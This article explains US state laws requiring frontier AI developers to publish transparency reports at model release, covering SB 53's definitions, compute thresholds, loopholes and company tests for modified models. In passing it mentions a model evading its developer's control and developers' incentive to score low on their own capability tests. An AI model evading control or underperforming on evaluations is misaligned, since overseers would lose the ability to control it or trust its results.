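# Mandated transparency reports at the release of new frontier AI models

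## What a release-time transparency report is and how the duty arose

A release-time transparency report is a public document in which the developer of an advanced AI model describes the model. Large companies also summarise how they assessed it for catastrophic risks. Many AI companies already published similar reports voluntarily. California was the first state to require them, through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

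Under SB 53, a company that has trained a new frontier model must post a report about it on its own website before or when it makes the model available to customers, whether through a chatbot, paid access for programmers or a download. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires every covered developer to provide seven basic items, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and whatever else it did to follow its own safety framework. It may include all of this in a longer document such as a system card, the safety write-up that AI companies commonly publish with a model. The developer does not need anyone's approval to release the model, and SB 53 contains no power to stop the release.

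### The statutory definitions

The duty's scope depends on terms defined in section 22757.11. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the section in full in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

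Deploying a frontier model triggers the report. To deploy is to "make a frontier model available to a third party" for "use, modification, copying ...". The definition sets no minimum audience, so a private sale to one business customer appears to count. It exempts access that a developer gives "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", so a company can let an outside group test an unreleased model without publishing a report. Illinois uses the same wording but adds researching to the exempt purposes.

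Catastrophic risk is the subject of the report's most important part, and the term has a narrow meaning. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer's own development, storage or use of the model can give rise to the risk, as well as its deployment. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

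- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes some risks even where the harm would be that large, so a company could satisfy the law with a report that doesn't cover them. A developer may disregard the lawful activity of the federal government, information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model's own contribution was not material. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The harm also has to come from one incident, which excludes losses that build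 up through many separate small frauds, as well as bias and job losses on any scale.

The last term is the frontier AI framework, a written set of technical and organisational protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Each large developer writes its own, choosing the capability thresholds that it considers a concern and describing what it will do when a model reaches them. Its release reports summarise the assessments it made under that framework. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk. A release report therefore cannot be more demanding than the developer's own framework.

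SB 53 requires developers to disclose information in four ways. The framework is a standing document that a large developer must publish, follow and review at least once a year. The transparency report covers one model and is published at its release. Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model, to that office within 15 days of discovering them. The public can read only the first two. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, but from January 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual account of incidents.

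### From a vetoed bill to a commissioned report

The duty grew out of a much more ambitious bill that never became law. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, including a way to shut the whole system down, to assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm, and to hire independent auditors. It would also have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the scheme. Public disclosure was secondary, and the public would have had access to redacted versions of the records that the other duties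 produced.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but asked for a solution better grounded in evidence.

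The next law, SB 53, keeps the same computing threshold despite the complaint about size, but it changes how much the state demands of the companies above it. The reasoning for that change came from a group of academics whom Newsom asked for a report. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which offered principles under the motto "trust but verify" and endorsed no particular bill.

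### The "trust but verify" argument

Legislators who regulate early, on little evidence, may impose useless rules, but if they wait for proof of danger, it may arrive too late to act on. Bommasani and colleagues propose laws that generate evidence as a way out of this dilemma. They argue that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and how they might go wrong, so the state should trust their expertise and have them publish what they know. But developers also have a commercial interest in what they publish, so people without such an interest must be able to check it.

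Much of the support for this comes from history. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Much of what they knew came out only through litigation, which ended in a 1998 settlement with state attorneys general. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The cases show that a firm can know about a danger long before the public does. They are weaker evidence that a mandatory report would have helped, because a cigarette maker willing to mislead the public in 1954 could also have written a misleading summary. Bommasani and colleagues accept this point, which is why they call transparency insufficient without independent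 verification.

They also had more direct evidence that voluntary disclosure was patchy. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they make public, and the developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about mitigations.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies should disclose this information publicly rather than only to a regulator, because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify harms from technology, and government has limited resources for the job. They also expect public disclosure to encourage competition on safety. Once companies have to show their safety practices and others can verify them, a company that falls short will attract scrutiny, which gives its rivals a reason to do better. They think the burden should be modest because companies already produce much of the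 information for internal use. They would withhold specific details about vulnerabilities from the public until those who can fix them have been warned, and they suggest that some commercially sensitive information could go to the government alone.

One objection to mandated disclosure is that it can become a substitute for action, which some scholars call "transparency washing". One reply is that public reports put information in the hands of many people who can act on it, provided there is a concrete plan for using it. Mandated reports also raise a constitutional problem in the United States, because a law that makes companies publish information compels speech. American courts are more likely to uphold such a law when the required information is factual and uncontroversial. A release date clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that a summary of how likely a model is to help someone build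 a weapon does.

### What California's lawmakers expected

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and amendments narrowed it considerably before the final votes in September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They no longer required developers to publish risk assessments of models used internally, and instead had them send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. They also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

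To explain the purpose of the release report, the committee borrowed the tobacco comparison, arguing that companies should have to disclose risks up front so that they cannot withhold what they know. It was also concerned about model cards, the short documents that developers were already publishing to describe a model's uses and limits. These varied so widely in depth that a reader could wrongly conclude that some models were inherently safer than others. In the Act's findings, the legislature similarly complains that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail, and concludes that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. It lists accountability, competition and public trust as further benefits. Newsom stressed public trust when he signed the Act, according to his press release, quoted by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

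Anthropic, the developer of Claude, supported the bill for a different reason. It wrote to the committee that the requirements would formalise what it and several rivals already did, and that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. On that view, the report is meant to keep existing practice from slipping, and it succeeds if companies keep disclosing when doing so becomes inconvenient. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless it was amended. They were worried about trade secrets and security, and argued for exempting confidential information from disclosure altogether instead of making developers justify each redaction.

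Reporting under the text that passed looks likely to be less standardised than hoped. Every report has to cover the same headings, but each large developer measures its models against its own framework, so two reports can both comply and still be hard to compare. The loss of the audits also left fewer ways to verify what developers report. The remaining safeguards are a ban on materially false or misleading statements, protection for employees who report problems, and the attorney general's power to seek civil penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, presents SB 53 as a way for government bodies to check what companies claim, but adds that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

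### New York and Illinois

Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York came close to copying it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two versions, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original required a safety protocol and annual independent audits but no release report. It also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version drops the audits and the prohibition and requires a transparency report similar to California's. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

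Legislators in both states first wanted to keep dangerous models off the market, but they dropped the power to forbid a release and settled for requiring companies to publish their own account of the danger at release. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can still make rules under the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate on 21 May 2026 and 110 to 0 in the House six days later. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July. In remarks reported by the Daily Herald, he argued that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the aim was to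 put safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe. The release report the Act requires is nearly identical to California's, except that large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The Act also requires an annual independent audit of large developers, which the other two states had dropped.

Law-firm summaries leave it unclear whether the Illinois transparency reports are due in 2027 or 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read either way. Its opening points list only the framework and the audits as postponed to 2028, but a later sentence begins with the date 1 January 2028 and then lists all the core duties, including transparency reports.

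Under the enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer that deploys a new frontier model on or after 1 January 2027 owes a transparency report. The 2028 date in section 10 applies to the framework, in subsection (a), and to the audits, in subsection (d). Subsection (c), which contains the transparency report, has no starting date of its own, so it follows the general rule in section 99, under which the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

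This leaves a year in which a large developer must summarise the assessments it made under its frontier AI framework, although Illinois does not require it to have a framework until 2028. The Act probably requires the summaries during that year from any large developer that already has a framework, because it defines a framework as a set of documented protocols, regardless of which state's law prompted the developer to write them. California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so the companies concerned should already have one. A company might still argue that Illinois requires only the basic items until 2028.

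Federal law could still displace all three statutes. The White House was urging Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws, and Cooley advised developers that the California and New York laws stand until Congress or the courts act. In November 2026 Ziosi still treated SB 53 as a law that California was implementing and federal policy as undecided, which suggests that the override was still a proposal at the start of December.

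## Which developers and models are covered

A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report the seven basic items when it releases the model. If its revenue is also more than $500 million, it must include the risk summaries. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds as California.

The computing test applies to each model separately, so a company that has already trained a frontier model does not have to publish a report when it releases another model below the computing threshold. The revenue test applies to the whole company and counts all gross revenue, whether or not it comes from AI.

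### Counting the operations

An operation is roughly one addition or one multiplication. Analysts usually estimate the total for a training run with a simple formula:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, on any given piece of text. Tokens are the words and parts of words that the model processes in training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change that parameter, which gives the factor of six.

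Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25, operations, which is 4% below the 10^26 threshold. If the developer then uses another 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

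Section 22757.11, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the developer to add the computing power used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change it makes to an existing model. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

The definition is less clear about computing that supports training without being part of it. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many attempts, and these probably count, because the learning can't happen without them. Developers also use existing models to write training text, and they run experiments before the main training run. The definition mentions neither, so two developers near the threshold could do the same work and report different totals.

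### Start-ups below the revenue line

The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but revenue is a poor measure of what an AI start-up can build. A start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors and earned $50 million from customers could train a model as capable as any on the market. At release, it would have to publish only the basic items. It would also have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a frontier AI framework or have to publish any risk assessment.

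The test also applies with a delay, so if the start-up's revenue passed $500 million in March 2027, it would become a large developer in January 2028. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a subsidiary must count its parent's revenue, but not the revenue of an investor with a large minority stake and no control. According to the Act's findings, smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and further legislation may then be needed.

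### Distilled, borrowed and foreign models

Distillation means training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher, then uses the teacher to train a student with another 2 × 10^25. The student is a new model with its own training run, and the definition doesn't clearly count the teacher's computing toward it. If the company releases only the student, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for either model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warns that developers could bypass SB 53 in this way and suggests counting the teacher's computing as well. That would prevent the bypass, but it would be hard to apply when the teacher belongs to another company that keeps its training figures secret.

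A company that only buys access to someone else's model and builds a product around it has not trained a model, so it does not have to publish a report. Companies that fine-tune a model are harder to classify. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, the model's total training compute would seem to include Alibaba's original training, and Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer.

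Airbnb could reasonably argue that it isn't covered. The statute defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and Airbnb itself would have used very little. But this clause refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which uses the running total of computing power. Counting only what each company used itself seems the more natural reading, but it creates a gap. If one company trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and released it for download, and another added 6 × 10^25 more, the result would be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer. Curl would count the full total but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business, such as Google and Microsoft.

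The definitions do not exempt foreign companies, and posting a model for download counts as deploying it. A Chinese developer such as Alibaba would therefore appear to need a report for any open-weight model that passed the threshold, at least if it made the model available in California. But Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose how much computing Qwen took. California's attorney general would have to establish the figure and then collect a penalty from a company overseas.

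### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

When SB 53 passed, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded the threshold but expected many more to do so later, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast of around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, still associated the leading models with roughly 10^27 operations.

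Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms and thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations.

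Anthropic appears to count computing in much the same way as the statute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. The two counts may still differ when Anthropic makes a new model by continuing to train an old one. The statute adds the old model's computing to the total, but it is unclear from the reported clarification whether Anthropic's figures include it.

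If the totals do match the statutory count, SB 53 required no transparency report for most of the year's Claude models, so Anthropic's system cards for them would be voluntary under California law. The cards would also have less legal force, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers only risk from frontier models.

Anthropic remains a large frontier developer as long as it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the 10^26 threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models are above it, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 too. But the Act would not cover a rival that kept all its models below the threshold. That rival would not have to produce a framework or incident reports, however capable its models were.

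### Computing power and its alternatives

The best argument for a computing threshold is that it's easy to apply. Developers plan training runs in advance, so they know before spending the money whether the law will cover the model, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues call such thresholds an excellent initial filter, to be paired with other tools such as tests of what a model can do.

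A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* warned in April 2025 that better algorithms and distillation could make such thresholds obsolete. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 give about three times as much capability-relevant training per operation. If so, a model that used to need 3 × 10^26 operations now needs 10^26, which has the same effect as tripling the threshold.

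Outsiders also have trouble checking the number of training operations, since the leading companies usually keep it secret. Nesov estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, then lowered the estimate after Anthropic's statement.

One response, which Anthropic (2026) proposed in June, is to lower the training compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the figure that the European Union already uses. Developers above that threshold would be covered only if they also had over $500 million a year in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups, which SB 53 mostly misses. Counting only AI revenue would exclude many companies whose main business is something else.

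Sacks objects that a 10^25 threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and so give the richest laboratories an advantage. In an October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that a draft bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The financial tests in Anthropic's June proposal would address much of this objection by exempting start-ups that met neither test, though the draft bill may differ from the proposal. A lower threshold may also affect Anthropic more than any other company. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a lower threshold could cover more of its models than of theirs.

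If algorithms keep improving, lowering the threshold is only a temporary fix, and Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. Such a threshold would track the danger more closely, but a developer can't be sure of a model's capabilities before training and testing it. The developer would also have an incentive to get low scores on its own tests, because low scores would keep the model below the threshold.

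Which models are covered also depends on the measure used to set the threshold. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. In figures that 机器之心 reproduces from Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but a worse score on Anthropic's broad index of capabilities (137 against 149). A threshold based on loss could therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, even though o3 was more capable.

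Another approach is to select companies by size and require reports on all their important models. Distilled models would then be covered through their developers, and companies could not leave the scheme by training more efficiently. This approach still needs a rule for which releases are important enough. Anthropic suggests requiring a system card when a model is materially more capable in a listed area of risk than the company's earlier covered models, or has materially weaker safeguards. Combining a financial test for companies with a capability test for releases looks better suited to the models of 2026 than a test of computing power alone, although it would leave developers more room for judgement.

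### The yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether and how to change the definitions that set SB 53's scope (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer). The department must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also take account of similar thresholds in federal law and international standards.

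The statute lets the department only recommend changes to the definition, though Curl describes it as able to make them itself. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Changing either number therefore requires a new law.

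The department has published a call for comments but, as far as the public record shows, no recommendations. The California Department of Technology's page on the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, invited comments from anyone and promised to read those that arrived before 1 June 2026. In August, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, in the state's register California Agency Reports, listed the first report as due on 1 January 2027 and none as filed. Anthropic disclosed its training figures six months after the comment period closed, which left the department less than a month to take them into account.

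## What counts as a new or substantially modified model

Developers keep changing their models after release by training them further, connecting them to new tools, building specialised versions and adjusting their safeguards. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", but it defines neither "new" nor "substantially modified".

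The count of training operations carries over from one version to the next, so any version a developer makes by training its own frontier model further is also a frontier model, however small the change. Whether that version needs a report depends on whether it is "new" or "substantially modified," and neither term is defined.

### The statutory wording

SB 53 requires a large developer's frontier AI framework to describe how the developer decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures" (section 22757.12(a)(6), as reproduced by Public.Law), but it does not define "substantially modified". The requirement is easy to miss because it comes at the end of a sentence about updating the framework. The law firm DLA Piper's summary of the Act, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), omits it from its list of a framework's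 contents.

A company's own test probably doesn't bind a court. Subsection (c), which imposes the reporting duty, contains no phrase such as "as determined by the developer", so a court could find a change substantial even if the company had classed it as minor. But without a statutory definition, a judge would probably give some weight to a reasonable published test that the company had followed.

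A large developer must also follow the test it writes, because it must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promised a report after every 10% increase in training computing would plainly be in breach if it skipped one, but a breach would be much harder to prove if it had promised a report after "significant" changes. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their tests vague. They can also change their tests, and a large developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so the public might learn of a looser test only after a release that relied on it.

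Smaller frontier developers must also report substantially modified models, but they don't need a framework, so they never have to explain how they decide which models qualify. According to DLA Piper, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large developers. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises developers to define "substantial modification" in internal policy and mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural change. An internal definition would help a company's staff, but outsiders couldn't see it.

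If further training takes a model past 10^26 operations for the first time, it becomes a frontier model, so it should automatically count as new even if users notice little difference.

New York's law has the same trigger, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The firm's list of what a New York framework must contain includes updating the framework but not a test for modified models. This is weak evidence that New York dropped the requirement, since DLA Piper's summary of the California law omits it too. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules after public notice and comment. That power looks broad enough for it to define "substantially modified", although a developer could argue that the legislature meant to leave the decision to companies. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power, and California's yearly review covers only the definitions of frontier models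 and their developers.

The same question will arise in Illinois from January 2027, a year before the state requires a framework in which a company could explain its test.

### The companies' tests

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains an unusually explicit test. Meta promises a "preparedness report" for any frontier model that it trains from scratch. It also promises one for an update to an existing model in any of these situations:

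- the update involves a substantial increase in computing over the cumulative total for the last version that had a report;
- the model has crossed one of Meta's risk thresholds;
- significant changes, such as new tools or the ability to handle images or speech, "materially increase capabilities in preparedness-relevant domains", meaning chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

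Meta gives no figure for "substantial" or "materially", and it qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate". Other modifications inherit the risk rating of the underlying model and need no new report. These can include fine-tuning and tools that increase the model's dangerous capabilities, if Meta considers the modification "non-material".

OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, as its compliance document for both California and the European Union, but the framework does not use the phrase "substantially modified" (OpenAI, 2026). For models covered by EU law, OpenAI will update its report if it has reason to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples of this are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a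 serious incident.

The document's closest thing to a California test is a paragraph on "light touch" evaluations, which OpenAI says it may run when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the report needs updating. OpenAI gives no criteria for deciding this, so it's doubtful that the framework contains the description that section 22757.12(a)(6) requires. OpenAI could reply that the evaluations are its method and that the law sets no minimum level of detail.

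xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has much the same problem. xAI (2025) declared that its framework complied with SB 53, but included no test for modified models. In its June revision, xAI (2026) promised a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and added optional smaller evaluations, in wording very close to OpenAI's of a month earlier. The release of an updated model may prompt one, as may a serious incident or a riskier use of the model.

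Anthropic's proposals for federal legislation show how its thinking has developed, though they don't determine what it must do under SB 53. In 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* called for developers to update a system card if they "substantially revised" the model. That December, when it introduced its California framework, Anthropic made a similar proposal using the phrase "substantially modified". Its June 2026 proposal replaces the general phrase with two specific comparisons, one of capabilities and one of safeguards.

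| | Added computing | Gain in capability | Changed safeguards | Left to the company's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | New report after a substantial increase since the last reported version | New report after a material gain in a covered risk area, or on crossing a risk threshold | Update to the old report if the risk assessment materially changes | What is "substantial" or "material" |
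| OpenAI | No test | For EU-covered models, an update if the gain undermines the basis for accepting the risk | The same EU test | Everything specific to California |
| xAI | No test | An updated model may prompt a smaller evaluation | A change in the basis for accepting the risk may prompt one | Whether to evaluate, and what then needs a report |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | No test | System card if materially more capable in a listed risk area than earlier covered models | System card if materially weaker | What is "material" |

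Other companies' frameworks also rely on measured capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. The latest version adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks abilities such as offensive cyber operations and expert-level autonomy. Companies can use such levels to decide when to examine a model more closely, but the levels would make a coarse test for reporting, because a model could improve a great deal without reaching the next one.

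The number of separate tests could grow. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean company Naver. Any of them that became a large frontier developer would have to describe its own test.

### Point releases and coding variants

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. In a separate disclosure about training data, xAI says that training began around September 2024 for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and a coding model, but in May 2025 for Grok 4.1. Grok 4 may therefore have more in common with Grok 3 than Grok 4.1 has with Grok 4. Meta's test is sensibly based on computing and capabilities rather than version numbers, and OpenAI's EU triggers are based on capabilities alone.

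A coding variant can change the risks even if the company sells it for a narrower purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) covers a coding model built on an update to the company's general reasoning model. OpenAI called it the most capable model at cyber tasks that it had deployed, although it remained below the company's "High" threshold for cybersecurity. Meta's test would probably require a report for such a model, because a material gain in cyber capability is enough even if the model crosses no threshold. Anthropic's proposal would too, if the gain over earlier models was material. It is less clear whether OpenAI's EU triggers would require one, because the company could agree that capabilities had changed but maintain that its reasons for accepting the risk still held.

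OpenAI gave this variant its own system card before SB 53 took effect. It published another safety report with GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, after the law came into force, according to Fortune (2026). The article covered a watchdog group's disputed allegation that the release broke the law. OpenAI has therefore reported on coding variants, though its framework doesn't clearly commit it to do so for every update.

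### Context, tools and safeguards

None of the tests mentions the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A longer window could help a model find security flaws by letting it read more of a program together, but the developer would need to test the model to know how much. OpenAI and xAI say only that they may run evaluations after an update, so a developer following either framework could lengthen the window without measuring the effect.

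The tests deal better with new tools. Meta lists code execution, biological analysis and software that lets a model work as an agent, provided that they materially increase a dangerous capability. OpenAI's triggers cover integrations that materially increase risk. SB 53 itself is less certain, because a company that adds a tool without retraining the model could argue that only the product has changed, an argument that Meta's test avoids.

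Meta's test can miss a model that becomes more dangerous because its safeguards were removed. Suppose a company switches off the filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The model can now give dangerous help, but its underlying capabilities haven't changed. Meta assigns its risk thresholds before counting any safeguards, so the model wouldn't cross a new one. Meta would have to update the existing report promptly if the change materially altered its risk assessment, but the update could still come after the filter was gone. SB 53 requires the report on a substantially modified model no later than its deployment. Anthropic's proposal is stronger here because it requires a system card when safeguards become materially weaker.

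### Silent updates and customers' fine-tunes

Companies can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. SB 53 doesn't exempt unannounced updates, and giving customers access to the altered model appears to count as deployment. Neither Meta's test nor Anthropic's proposal depends on a change of name, so a large enough unannounced update would require a report under both. But outsiders would struggle to notice a missing report, because they might see the model behave differently without being able to tell whether the company had retrained it, changed its instructions or adjusted a filter.

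Customer fine-tuning may produce far too many versions to report. A bank that pays to fine-tune a frontier model on its own documents gets a modified version from the developer, and thousands of other customers may do the same. Meta presumes that non-material fine-tuning leaves the risk rating unchanged. That is reasonable for the bank's documents, but much less so for a customer who trains away the model's refusals. One practical solution is for the developer to assess the worst that customers could plausibly do with its fine-tuning service and include the results in the original model's report. Meta similarly tests models with the tools available in the planned deployment to estimate the upper limit of risk. If a customer downloads a model and fine-tunes it independently, the question is whether the customer is itself a frontier developer.

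### GPT-4.1 as a test case

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. It used "frontier" to mean something like the most advanced models available. No law then required a report, so OpenAI could decide what the word meant and whether a model that was not "frontier" needed a report.

That reason would not work under SB 53, which defines a frontier model only by the computing used to train it, regardless of whether the company has a better model. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing it used to train GPT-4.1. If a similar release today fell below the law's threshold, California would not require a report. If it exceeded the threshold, OpenAI would have to publish one unless it could argue that the release was a modest revision of an existing frontier model. OpenAI now says it documents its risk assessments in a transparency report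 for models covered by its framework, which include all frontier models under California's definition.

If OpenAI did treat GPT-4.1 as a revision, the result of a capability test would depend on which earlier model OpenAI compared it with. GPT-4.1 was better at coding than GPT-4o, the general model it was meant to improve on, so a comparison with GPT-4o might show a material gain. But OpenAI already had separate reasoning models that were stronger on many difficult problems. Anthropic's proposal compares a release with all of the company's earlier covered models, so it might not require a system card for a model like GPT-4.1. Meta's computing test uses the last version with a report as its baseline, but its capability test doesn't specify one.

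Comparing a new model with the company's best model is defensible if the aim is to warn the public about new dangers. It works less well if the report is also meant to tell customers about the model they are using. A cheaper model might reach many more people than the best one and have weaker safeguards.

### Arguments about developer discretion

Developers know what they have changed, and their techniques change faster than statutes. A definition written around the main training run would have missed much of the later progress from reinforcement learning. Giving developers discretion means trusting them, and *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. Discretion may also have helped such laws to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington research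 institute CSIS, finds that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice.

Discretion also keeps the number of reports manageable. A company may update a model many times a year, and requiring a full risk assessment for every correction would use up testing time and make the important reports harder to find. It could also delay safety improvements, such as an update that makes a model refuse more requests for help with weapons.

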